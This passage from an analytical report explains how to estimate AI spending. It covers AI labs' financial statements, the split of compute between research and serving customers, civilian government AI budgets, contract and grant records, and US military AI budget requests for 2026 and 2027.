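| Compute and infrastructure | 8.945 | 9.863 | 18.808 |
| All other operating costs | 8.034 | 7.660 | 15.694 |
| Total operating costs | 16.979 | 17.523 | 34.502 |
| Operating loss | 0.693 | 0.567 | 1.260 |
| Net loss | 80.748 | 23.291 | 104.039 |

Total operating costs are the best starting point for estimating what a lab spends, and the net loss is a very poor one. Anthropic's net loss in the first half was almost five times its operating costs, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge. Investors held notes and other instruments that they could exchange for shares. These became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and the company had to record the increase as a cost, although it paid nobody. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the same six months at plus $3.9 billion.

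The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13.07 billion, leaving an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

That payment, nearly $17 billion, is an imperfect measure of OpenAI's compute bill. It leaves out compute that OpenAI rents from other providers, and it includes the share of revenue that OpenAI has paid Microsoft, which bought no compute. That share is widely reported as 20%, which would be $2.6 billion on 2025 revenue.

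The two labs also group their costs differently. OpenAI's statement has a line for "cost of revenue", the cost of delivering the product to customers, and about 81% of it went to Microsoft. Anthropic combines research and customer compute under "compute and infrastructure". A table with these two lines side by side would compare OpenAI's cost of serving customers with Anthropic's cost of all compute.

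### Why compute and R&D overlap

Anthropic's R&D expense in the first half of 2026 was $9.74 billion, according to the trade publication R&D World. Together with the $8.945 billion for compute and infrastructure, that makes $18.7 billion, which is $1.7 billion more than the company's total operating costs, so at least $1.7 billion must be counted in both figures. The overlap is larger than that, because total operating costs also include sales staff, lawyers and managers, whose pay belongs in neither figure.

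The overlap arises because the compute line groups costs by what the company bought, and the R&D figure groups them by what the company used them for. Rent for chips that train a new model belongs in both. Suppose research took $6 billion of the compute. The rest of the costs then follow by subtraction:

| First half of 2026 ($ billion) | Research | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 6.00 | 2.95 | 8.95 |
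| People and other costs | 3.74 | 4.29 | 8.03 |
| Total | 9.74 | 7.24 | 16.98 |

The totals come from the accounts, but the four figures inside the table depend on the assumption that research took $6 billion of the compute. If it took $5 billion instead, research's people and other costs would rise to $4.74 billion. An analyst can describe Anthropic's spending with either the row totals or the column totals, but adding the research total to the compute total would count the $6 billion twice.

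### Separating compute from people

Where a cost appears depends on whether the company rents its compute or owns it.

| Cost | A lab that rents | A group that owns |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' salaries | R&D expense | R&D expense, with all other engineers |
| Stock-based pay | With the employee's salary | With the employee's salary |
| Chips for research | Rent, as an expense when used | Capital expenditure, then depreciation in R&D |
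| Chips for customers | Rent, in cost of revenue or a compute line | Capital expenditure, then depreciation in cost of revenue |
| Technicians in the data centre | Inside the rent | Payroll |
| Data licences and labelling | Usually R&D expense | Usually R&D expense |

Spending on data is hard to classify as either compute or people. A licence to train on a newspaper's archive is neither. An invoice from a labelling firm mostly covers the wages of people the lab doesn't employ. If the lab instead uses one of its own models to generate the training data, the cost is compute.

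Stock-based pay can change the split a great deal. A company that pays staff partly in shares estimates the shares' value when it grants them, and records that value as an expense over the years employees take to earn them. If the company's valuation triples, new grants of the same number of shares produce three times the expense, even if the company hires no extra staff and spends no extra cash.

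Excluding some costs turns Anthropic's third-quarter loss into a profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable charges. On revenue of $16.956 billion, that is a profit of about $2.5 billion, compared with the reported loss of $0.6 billion. The excluded costs were therefore about $3.1 billion, of which about $2.0 billion came from a programme that matches employees' donations and roughly $1.1 billion was stock-based pay.

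Compute and infrastructure made up 56% of Anthropic's operating costs in that quarter. Excluding the donation charge raises the share to 64%, and also excluding stock-based pay raises it to 68%, assuming the compute line contains no stock-based pay. An analyst comparing labs should calculate the share the same way for each, and probably show it both with and without stock-based pay.

A stock market listing can cause a sudden jump in a company's recorded staff costs. Private companies often grant shares that employees receive only if the company lists or someone buys it. Under American rules, a company generally records no cost for these shares until that happens, and then immediately records the full cost of what employees have already earned. A $5 billion catch-up charge in a quarter like Anthropic's third would have cut compute's share of costs from 56% to 44%.

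Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, take a more optimistic view of this separation. They propose tracking the capital share of AI R&D spending, because it should rise as AI systems take over work from human researchers:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

They rate the feasibility of this measure as high, and describe separating compute from labour costs as "straightforward accounting".

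A company's finance department can tell chip costs from staff costs, because the bill for chips comes from a cloud provider and the bill for staff from the payroll system. But the formula uses only the compute costs of R&D, so the company must also divide its compute between research and customers. Chan and colleagues treat that division as a separate metric, and acknowledge that categorising uses is the main challenge and that results may not be comparable between companies. The capital share has the same weakness, because its numerator depends on the same categories.

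Comparisons between companies also depend on whether each lab rents its data centres or runs its own. When a lab switches from renting to running its own, the technicians' wages move from compute costs to labour costs, although the same people may be doing the same work. Anthropic is moving towards dedicated infrastructure of its own, which it calls Anthropic Direct, so its future figures may not be comparable with those for 2026. If some of the new contracts are leases that the accounts treat like purchases, part of the cost will be recorded as interest, which is not an operating cost.

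Chan and colleagues note that prices can also change the capital share. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose by 78% between the second and third quarters, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion. The third-quarter figure included $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. If the short-term compute cost 50% more per chip-hour, and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, the third-quarter bill at multi-year prices would have been $8.2 billion, an increase of 48%. A forecaster who treated the whole 78% as growth in computing capacity would then greatly overestimate that growth.

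### Separating research from serving customers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated how much of two labs' compute spending went to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects these estimates and adds a bound from Anthropic's accounts.

| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters | R&D (Epoch AI) |
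| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | R&D (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | R&D (Epoch AI) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers (Gan) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers (Gan) |

Epoch AI's three figures are shares of dollars, not chip-hours, and they include some safety work. Epoch AI used public information about OpenAI's spending for the 2024 estimate. Chan and colleagues cite this estimate as an example of what outsiders can do, but point out that estimates from dollar spending can't show in detail how a company uses its compute.

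Estimates of this kind are sensitive to the cost of inference. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on compute, and an outsider estimates the research portion by subtracting the cost of serving users. Research would account for 63% of compute spending if serving users cost $3 billion, but 50% if it cost $4 billion.

Spending on research compute can grow even as its share of total compute spending falls. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year. If it tripled between 2024 and 2025 while the research share fell from three quarters to half, spending on research compute doubled.

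Gan's bound for 2026 comes from Anthropic's financial statements. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute in the first half of the year. At most 27% of that, or about $2.4 billion, went to compute for paying customers, so at least 73%, or about $6.5 billion, went elsewhere.

Multiplying the 73% by the $8.9 billion is valid only if both describe the same spending. They appear to, since they cover the same six months and come from the same filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, also applies the split to the $8.9 billion, with most of it going to R&D and less than a third to customers. However, Gan writes of compute spending, and the line in the accounts also covers infrastructure. If a tenth of that line were not compute, the $6.5 billion would fall to $5.9 billion. Applying the 73% to the R&D expense would be a mistake, because that expense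 already excludes the cost of serving customers and includes salaries.

The $6.5 billion is a minimum for everything except paying customers, including research, free users and Anthropic's own use of its models. The amount for research alone could be higher or lower. If paying customers took the full 27%, and free users and non-research internal use took 10%, research took 63%, or $5.6 billion. If paying customers took only 20% and the 10% is unchanged, research took $6.3 billion. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July. That is a share of research compute, not of the whole $8.945 billion.

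An outsider also can't calculate Anthropic's capital share precisely from these figures. If research took just over half of the compute bill, the least that fits Downing's account, the capital share was about 46%. If research took the whole $6.5 billion, the share was 67%, and it could be higher if paying customers took less than 27%. The accounts are detailed by industry standards, but they leave a range of more than 20 percentage points for a measure meant to be simple to calculate.

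A company's revenue is a poor guide to its spending on compute for paying customers. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to 程's *Anthropic上半年平均每天亏30亿* (2026). With Gan's upper bound of 38% for that year, at most $2.8 billion of this went to serving paying customers, or 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Applying that ratio to revenue in the first half of 2026 would give $9.9 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for the period. The maximum calculated from the accounts for those six months was 15 cents per dollar.

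Even the company's own split of its computing costs depends partly on an accounting choice. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs to research, model development, customers and internal use, according to Gan. A lab has to keep some chips free for busy hours and decide which use to charge for them. Suppose customers use 25 of every 100 chip-hours, research uses 60, and 15 stand idle in case customers need them. Customers' share is 40% if the lab charges the idle time to them, 29% if it divides the idle time in proportion to use, and 25% if it charges the idle time to research. A published split is much more useful if the company explains which rule it used.

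### Expenses beside commitments

Anthropic's accounts also show that a lab's contracts can far exceed its current costs. The amended filing puts purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is 48 times Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026. The total includes deals signed after the end of September, so it is more recent than the other figures. The first filing had left the total blank, and Mowshowitz had put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Rijo reports that the stated commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

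The payment schedule is more useful than the total. About $70 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Sacra reports that Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion before 2031 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Subtracting the first year's $70 billion leaves about $378 billion for the next three and a quarter years, an average of $116 billion a year.

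For comparison, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter was equivalent to $39 billion a year. The total for 2026 would be about $29 billion if the fourth quarter matched the third. The $70 billion due over the next 12 months may differ from the expense Anthropic records in that period, because some payments may be deposits for capacity it will use later, and it may need to buy more short-term compute that is not yet under contract.

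## Counting civilian government spending

Governments publish far more about their spending than AI companies do, but few have a budget line for AI. A ministry may fund a university laboratory, buy fraud-detection software, build a supercomputer or take shares in a start-up, and record these as research, software, equipment and investments rather than as AI. Analysts can look for AI spending in official budget tables, contract records, grant records or project descriptions. For the United States, these methods give totals for the same year that differ by about $2 billion.

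### Official budget tables

Some governments ask every agency what it spends on AI and publish the answers in one table. The main American example comes from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on networking and information technology. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists a proposed AI R&D budget of $2.8 billion for fiscal year 2026. About $1.8 billion of that is core AI, meaning projects mainly about AI. The remaining $1.0 billion is the AI part of work in other fields, such as robotics and data management.

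Agencies decide for themselves how much of their work is AI, and they can change their minds. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) covers fiscal year 2024, and so does the 2026 edition:

| Fiscal year 2024 ($ million) | 2024 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 1,806 | 2,237 | +24% |
| AI within other fields | 1,208 | 1,674 | +39% |
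| All AI R&D | 3,013 | 3,911 | +30% |
| All networking and computing R&D | 10,552 | 11,218 | +6% |

The AI total rose by $898 million, but the total for all the research in the table rose by only $666 million. At least $232 million of the AI increase must therefore be work that agencies had previously counted as something else. The Department of Veterans Affairs raised its figure from $10 million to $47 million.

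The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, appear to calculate their AI spending as a fixed percentage of their spending on large-scale data management. The percentage is 30.5% for all three years in the 2024 edition's table and 40.3% for all three years in the 2026 edition's. The higher percentage added about $130 million to the NIH figure for 2024. This is an AI share coefficient like the OECD's, and while it stays fixed, readers can't tell from the figures whether the NIH are moving money from other data work to AI.

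Comparisons between years also depend on which stage of the budget the figures come from. The $2.8 billion proposed for AI R&D in 2026 is 15% less than the $3.3 billion proposed for 2025, but a third less than the $4.2 billion that agencies estimated for 2025. The National Science and Technology Council notes that actual spending on high-priority research tends to exceed the proposal, so comparing a proposal with an estimate can exaggerate a cut. The figures labelled "actual" are final budget authority, not outlays.

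A civilian total also has to exclude the military agencies. NITRD describes its AI series as "nondefense", yet the proposal for 2025 includes $676 million for the Defense Department and its research agency DARPA, a fifth of the total. According to Federal Budget IQ's *R&D in IT and Artificial Intelligence Resources and Focus Areas*, the edition for fiscal year 2023 was the first to include all unclassified defence programmes, so growth across that year partly reflects the wider coverage. Without the Defense Department, the figure for 2024 is $3.1 billion, which still includes $60 million for the agency that maintains nuclear weapons.

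The main gap in these tables is that they cover only research and development. If a tax office buys a finished AI product, the purchase doesn't appear.

### Contract and grant records

Contract records cover purchases, and typically give the buyer, the supplier, the amount and a short description that may not mention AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases of AI and 44 related contracts and agreements at four American agencies. One agency, the General Services Administration, had acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that the agency had not asked for. A search for "artificial intelligence" could easily miss that contract, and an analyst who found it would have to decide how much of the price was for the chatbot.

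GAO also found that agencies often buy AI as a continuing service. The bill may depend on how much staff use it, so the contract's value at signing is a poor guide to what the agency will pay. The agency may buy the computing for the service under a separate cloud contract. GAO did not calculate a total for federal AI purchases. After its auditors found AI uses, they had to ask agency officials which ones involved a contract.

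European contract records can overstate spending because public bodies often sign framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum value for orders over several years. If a health ministry signs a four-year framework with a ceiling of €100 million and orders €15 million of software, the published notice may show only the €100 million.

Grant records are easier to search because research funders usually publish a summary of each project. But they leave out research in the government's own laboratories and the general funding that many European universities receive, which pays a large part of their AI researchers' salaries. A funder may record all of a five-year grant in its first year, so a new programme can make the total jump even though the money is paid out over several years. Some money also appears twice, when a ministry makes a grant to a research council that then makes grants to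 universities.

### Classifying project descriptions

With tens of thousands of awards, an analyst needs a program to identify those that concern AI. The simplest program searches for keywords, but it will miss a project on "automated reading of X-rays" and wrongly include many agricultural projects on avian influenza, which is also abbreviated "AI". A language model avoids most such mistakes because it can use the context. However, its classifications depend on the model version and the instructions, so an analyst has to keep both fixed for every year of a series.

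Suppose a research council made 10,000 grants of $500,000 each, and 1,000 of them, worth $500 million, were for AI. A classifier finds 900 of these and misses 100. It also wrongly selects 5% of the other 9,000 grants, which is 450. The analyst therefore reports 1,350 AI grants worth $675 million, 35% more than the true amount, even though the classifier labeled 94.5% of all grants correctly. False positives outnumber misses here because there are nine times as many non-AI grants as AI grants.

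The analyst can correct the total by checking samples by hand. In this example, about two thirds of the selected grants would turn out to be for AI, and about 1.2% of the rejected ones:

corrected total = $675 million × 2/3 + $4,325 million × 1.2% ≈ $450 million + $50 million = $500 million

The second sample needs to be large because the analyst would expect to find only three or four AI projects among 300 rejected grants, and one more or fewer would change the total by about $14 million.

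Errors can also create a false trend. Applicants mention AI more often when it is fashionable. If this raised the share of non-AI grants wrongly counted as AI from 2% to 5%, the count would rise 25%, from 1,080 to 1,350, with no change in AI research.

Real awards also vary greatly in size, so a classifier's accuracy per award can differ a lot from its accuracy per dollar. It makes sense to check all the largest awards by hand and sample the rest.

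### The AI Index figures

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University's HAI institute, combines contract and grant records. It puts US federal spending on AI at $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, with $15.9 billion in grants, $3.9 billion in contracts and $0.65 billion in other transaction agreements, which are flexible deals outside the usual procurement rules. The average grant was $710,000 and the median was $304,000, so a fairly small number of large grants account for much of the money. The total for Europe is $3.7 billion, including $1.6 billion for the United Kingdom, $505 million for Germany and $320 million for France.

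The American and European totals are not comparable, and Stanford HAI presents them separately. The American total adds up obligations, and includes an award's obligations only from the point where AI first appears in it. The European total often relies on the ceilings of framework agreements. It excludes grants because Europe lacks systematic data on them. Over the same 12 years, American contracts and other transaction agreements totaled $4.6 billion, so the gap between American and European purchases is small. About 73% of that American spending came from the Defense Department.

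Leaving out grants makes a large difference to the total for Europe. The European Commission (2024) reports that the EU's research and digital programmes put more than €3 billion into AI in 2021 and 2022, which is nearly as much as the AI Index total for all of Europe over 12 years.

The US grant figures look high compared with the official table. Stanford HAI counts $5.05 billion of AI grants in 2024 and attributes about 38% of them, or $1.9 billion, to the National Science Foundation. The foundation reported $0.8 billion of AI research for fiscal year 2024, and only $2.0 billion for all its networking and computing research. One likely reason is that Stanford HAI counts the whole of any grant that involves AI, while the foundation counts only the AI part. Multi-year grants and grants wrongly classified as AI may also contribute.

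Stanford HAI compares the $20.4 billion of public spending over 12 years with $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 alone, a ratio of 14 to 1. Comparing the same private figure with public spending in 2024, about $5.9 billion, gives 49 to 1. The AI Index is right that public spending is modest, but its comparison makes the gap look much smaller than it is. The private figure is also mostly money raised rather than money spent.

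### Support that isn't ordinary spending

Governments also help AI firms in ways that don't appear in contract or grant records. The most useful common measure of this support is its cost to the government, which is often far less than the announced amount.

| Support | What to count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tax relief | Tax that the government gives up | A firm spends $100 million on AI research and gets a $20 million tax credit. Public support is $20 million. |
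| Loans | The value of the cheaper interest | A $1 billion, ten-year loan at 3%, when banks would charge 7%, saves the firm $40 million a year, worth about $280 million today. |
| Equity stakes | Money paid for the shares, with their current value listed separately | A government pays $50 million for shares that are later worth $80 million. |
| Public computing | The facility's cost × AI's share of its use | A supercomputer costs $200 million and AI takes 40% of its time. Count $80 million. |
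| Land and power | Market price minus the price charged | A 100-megawatt data centre that runs all year and pays 2 cents less per kilowatt-hour saves $17.5 million a year. |

Each kind of support can be counted twice. In the tax example, the firm pays $80 million and the government pays $20 million, for a total of $100 million. An analyst who adds the credit to the firm's reported R&D counts the $20 million twice and gets $120 million. Similarly, an analyst who counts the cost of a public supercomputer should not also count the value of the free computing time researchers receive on it.

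Announcements often combine public money with private money that the government hopes to attract. In January 2024 the European Commission launched a package for AI start-ups that it valued at around €4 billion. The parts it lists add up to €3.8 billion, including €2.1 billion for supercomputers and related work, €100 million of start-up support, and €1 billion that the Commission expected this support to attract. Without the expected €1 billion, the listed parts come to €2.8 billion, spread over the years to 2027.

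Figures for the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for risky new technology, show how grants and equity can be counted together. The European Commission says the fund provided €550 million of equity support to AI companies between 2018 and 2023. Elsewhere in the same document, it lists €105 million of grants and equity for 2019–2020, and €440 million of grants and proposed equity for 2021–2023. These add up to €545 million, so the "equity support" probably includes grants, as well as investments that the fund had proposed but not yet made.

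### Chinese guidance funds

The gap between announcement and investment is widest in China's government guidance funds. A central or local government sets up such a fund, puts in part of the money and invites state-owned companies, banks and private investors to provide the rest. The fund then buys stakes in companies in industries that the government wants to develop. In an invented but plausible case, the amounts might shrink like this:

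| Stage | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| Announced size of the fund | 10,000 |
| Promised by investors | 6,000 |
| Paid in | 4,000 |
| Invested in companies | 3,000 |
| Invested in AI companies | 600 |
| Government's own part, at 25% | 150 |

The government's own money in AI is 150 million yuan, or 1.5% of the headline figure. If state-owned companies and banks provided another 45% of the fund, an analyst who counts their money as public would report 420 million yuan instead. Either choice is defensible, but the analyst has to make the same one for every fund.

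In 2021 Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used Chinese-language sources to compare how much China's government guidance funds had announced with how much they had raised. By early 2020, 1,741 funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of their combined target of 11 trillion. Those totals cover all industries, and the funds may not have invested all the money they raised.

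Funds also invest in other funds. If a provincial fund of 10 billion yuan puts 4 billion into a city fund that also announces a size of 10 billion, the announced sizes add up to 20 billion, but the two funds have only 16 billion between them.

Records of individual investments are a much better basis for an AI total than funds' announced sizes, because the amount a fund invests can differ from its target. Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected such records for Chinese government funds from 2000 to 2023. They found about $912 billion of investment across all industries, of which about $184 billion went to 9,623 AI firms. Like the OECD's venture capital data, this total still counts everything invested in a firm classed as AI.

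The $184 billion averages $7.7 billion a year over 24 years. The annual amount was probably well above that in recent years, because guidance funds became common only after about 2014. The $184 billion is not directly comparable with the AI Index's $20.4 billion for the US government, because the two totals cover different periods and different kinds of spending. The Chinese funds bought shares that they may later sell, while most of the American money went to grants, which are not repaid.

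More recent announcements need the same treatment. In March 2025 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced a state venture capital fund that it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan. That sum includes money from local governments and private investors, covers several technologies besides AI, and is spread over 20 years.

### What auditors have found

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors reviewed the European Commission's AI plans and found that the Commission did not monitor investment systematically. The EU had a target for total AI investment, unchanged since 2018, but it was unclear how much each member state would contribute, and nobody had an overview for the EU as a whole. The auditors did find that the Commission had generally managed to increase AI research spending from the EU budget.

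The European Court of Auditors recommended that the European Commission tag AI spending across the entire EU budget with consistent criteria. The Commission refused, arguing that this would need new legal provisions and would burden the organisations that receive the money. It already tags AI in the projects of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The Commission rejected four of the eight parts of the auditors' recommendations, including one for national investment targets. The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024) largely supported the Commission's position, though member states agreed that the 2018 targets could no longer serve as a benchmark.

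The Commission's point about the burden is reasonable for programmes that national authorities run, because the Commission may not have a description of every project. The point is weaker for programmes the Commission runs itself, because its staff could classify existing project descriptions and check a sample without asking recipients for anything.

The European Commission did agree to monitor public and private investment together with the OECD. That cooperation produced the estimate of €257 billion for 2023. About €69 billion of it is public, but that part is also estimated using AI share coefficients. The EU now has the overview that the auditors had found lacking, but it still has no count of actual public spending on AI.

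The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that officials at all five agencies it interviewed about buying AI had difficulty understanding AI prices and overall costs. Some buyers considered only the cost of training a model and overlooked the infrastructure needed to keep it running. GAO also found that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration did not systematically collect lessons from their purchases, such as which contract terms had worked.

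All four agreed to change their policies, and Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026. Better records of contract terms could make AI purchases easier to identify, but GAO did not recommend that agencies report what they spend on AI.

### An order of work for a country analyst

An analyst starting on a new country should first choose the year, the level of government and the budget stage, then look for an official table. An official table is usually the best starting point because the agencies know their own projects. The analyst should subtract defence spending and compare the figures for the same year across at least two editions of the table to see how stable the agencies' definitions are. For the United States in 2024, this method gives $3.1 billion of civilian research.

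The analyst next adds contract records, which cover purchases that the research table leaves out. In 2024, about $210 million of the $810 million in American AI contracts and other transaction agreements, or 26%, came from outside the Defense Department. Some of that may be research that the table already includes, so the combined total is between $3.1 billion and $3.3 billion. For a European country, the analyst would also have to replace the ceilings of framework contracts with the value of actual orders wherever possible.

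Grant records and the official table cover much of the same money, so the records are more useful for checking the table than for adding to it. Excluding the Defense Department, the AI Index counts about $4.9 billion in American grants for 2024, and civilian contracts bring the total to $5.1 billion. A careful analyst would report a range of $3.1–5.1 billion, then read the largest grants to see how much of the difference is research that only partly concerns AI.

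Where no official table exists, the main estimate has to come from grant and contract records, and the hand-checked samples become essential. AI share coefficients are a last resort for estimating a single country's spending, especially if the country is small and has few patents.

Tax relief, loans, equity stakes, computing facilities, land and power belong in a separate table, with the cost to the government beside the announced amount. Many of these entries will be rough estimates, and some will be blank because a local government has kept the terms of a deal confidential. A blank is better than a zero, which readers could take to mean there was no support.

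## Estimating military and classified spending

The United States publishes more about its military budget than most countries, yet its Defense Department has struggled to work out what it spends on AI. In December 2020, Congress told the department to list all its AI activities with their budget lines and funding. The Joint AI Center, then the department's main AI office, delivered a first list in April 2021 with 685 projects but no estimate of their cost.

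### What the department could count

GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the inventory in two 2022 reports, both titled *Artificial Intelligence*. The February report covers weapon systems, and the March report covers the department's AI strategy and the inventory.

The Joint AI Center found the projects by analysing unclassified budget documents for research and procurement. Of these projects, 602 (88%) came from research budgets. The center left out classified projects and those paid for from the operations and maintenance account, which covers running costs, upkeep and civilian salaries, because neither set of documents was machine-readable. It could not estimate how many projects it had missed. Leaving out the operations and maintenance account would probably miss more AI spending now, because subscriptions to commercial AI services are often running costs.

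The costs were missing because AI is usually one part of a larger programme, and budget documents don't list its cost separately. For example, an Army official told GAO that about 70% of the money for Scarlet Dragon, a target-recognition system, came from Project Maven, the department's best-known AI programme. The other 30% came from the Tactical Radio Application Extension programme, where few analysts would look for AI. The department's reporting rules for information technology also exempt software embedded in most weapon systems. GAO surveyed 39 defence organisations and found no consistent definition of AI or way of tracking it.

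The US Department of Defense's published budget requests for AI were $841 million for 2021 and $874 million for 2022. They covered the Joint AI Center and some other investments, but not all of the department's AI work. Dividing $841 million by the department's 685 AI projects gives about $1.2 million each, but this average is meaningless because the two numbers cover different work. The center committed roughly $50 million in 2021 to a single project, a video system for drones.

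The recommendations page for GAO's March 2022 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists six of its seven recommendations as closed. The department issued a common vocabulary for AI in 2023. GAO closed the recommendation on the inventory because the department gave the White House budget office a roadmap for capturing its AI investments. The roadmap only sets out how to count them. The recommendation still open concerns who is responsible for what when defence organisations work together on AI.

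### One drone, three totals

Even with a complete list of projects, analysts would have to decide how much of each weapon's price to count as AI spending. Suppose an air force spends $2 billion in a year on 100 drones that can find and follow a vehicle without a pilot. Of this, $300 million goes to software, including flight control and communications, and $40 million of the software spending goes to training and testing the model that recognises vehicles.

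| What the analyst counts | Total | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The whole drone | $2,000 million | How much does the air force spend on weapons that use AI? |
| All its software | $300 million | How much of the budget depends on programmers? |
| The AI component | $40 million | How much does the air force spend on AI itself? |

The largest total is 50 times the smallest. The largest is also the easiest to calculate, because budget documents list weapons by name, while the $40 million may appear only in the contractor's internal accounts.

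The totals can also move in opposite directions. If the air force buys 80 drones the next year but doubles its spending on the recognition model, the whole-drone total falls by about a fifth while the AI component doubles.

Counting a weapon's full cost as AI spending is hardest to defend when the AI is an addition to an older design. GAO could link 17 of the department's 88 major weapon systems to projects in the inventory, including the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armoured truck. Few people would count the truck's full price as AI spending just because one project adds software to it. An analyst who has only the whole-weapon figure should label it "spending on systems that contain AI" and exclude it from any total for AI itself.

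### The 2026 and 2027 budget requests

When a reporter asked for the total AI request at the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a senior official answered with $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems". The department's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) gives the same sum for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", which can include aircraft that a person flies from the ground. Only $1.2 billion of it, or 9%, was for software and other technology shared across these systems.

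Press reports then described the spending more broadly. CDO Magazine (2025) said the $13.4 billion was for "artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy" and listed another $200 million for AI and automation technologies. The official had presented that $200 million as part of the funding for auditing the department's accounts. The $13.4 billion is also hard to trace. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) reports the results of a keyword search of the budget documents.

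The Department of War's 2027 budget request has a separate heading for AI. The figures below come mainly from the department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

| Request | Heading | $ billion | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 13.4 | Aircraft 9.4, surface vessels 1.7, shared software and technology 1.2, underwater systems 0.7, ground vehicles 0.2 |
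| 2027 | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | A new drone initiative 39.2, everything else 14.8 |
| 2027 | AI and joint command and control | 58.5 | AI infrastructure 46.0, putting AI into existing systems and work 6.8, battlefield command software 2.3, AI research 2.2 |

The like-for-like rise is from $13.4 billion to $54.0 billion. This is a fourfold increase, but the new drone initiative accounts for nearly all of it, and spending outside the initiative grew by only 10%, to $14.8 billion. A report that military AI spending had more than quadrupled, from $13.4 billion to $58.5 billion, would be comparing figures with different headings.

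Much of the drone initiative's funding isn't for AI. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the $39.2 billion includes $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $13.5 billion for logistics (such as leased sites and containers) and $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and upkeep. The remaining $4.5 billion is for the software and testing that let autonomous systems work together. Most definitions of AI would include that software, but the budget lists it under drones rather than AI.

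The $58.5 billion has the opposite problem because it includes systems for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed forces, although the Department of War elsewhere describes the whole sum as investment in AI. About 79% of it is for infrastructure, including government-owned computing centres and portable computing units for use near the front. Without infrastructure, the total is $12.5 billion.

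Published figures differ even for the infrastructure plan. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, gives $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing, while an article on the military news site Defence Blog gives $4.2 billion, which comes from the procurement budget alone. Both are probably parts of the plan's $46.0 billion total, so an analyst who read only the procurement budget would find only 9% of the plan.

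The drone figures are also easy to double-count. The slides in the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) list $53.6 billion for the drone initiative, including $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones, and a separate $20.6 billion for "other" autonomous systems. In the overview book, $20.6 billion is the total for defences against unmanned systems, which includes the same $14.4 billion. Adding the book's $20.6 billion to the slides' $53.6 billion therefore counts the $14.4 billion twice. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a similar figure, $54.6 billion, but this is the request for one office, which had $225.9 million the year before.

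The two 2027 headings in the table add up to $112.5 billion for AI and autonomy, assuming they don't overlap. Of that, $85.2 billion is multi-year money that depends on Congress passing a separate bill, so it doesn't belong in an annual total.

### What is public about secret budgets

The 2027 request also contains $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The Department of War says only that the money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and that the details are classified. This line is unusually informative for classified spending because its name mentions AI. American budget books also contain lines called simply "Classified Programs", which give an amount but no purpose.

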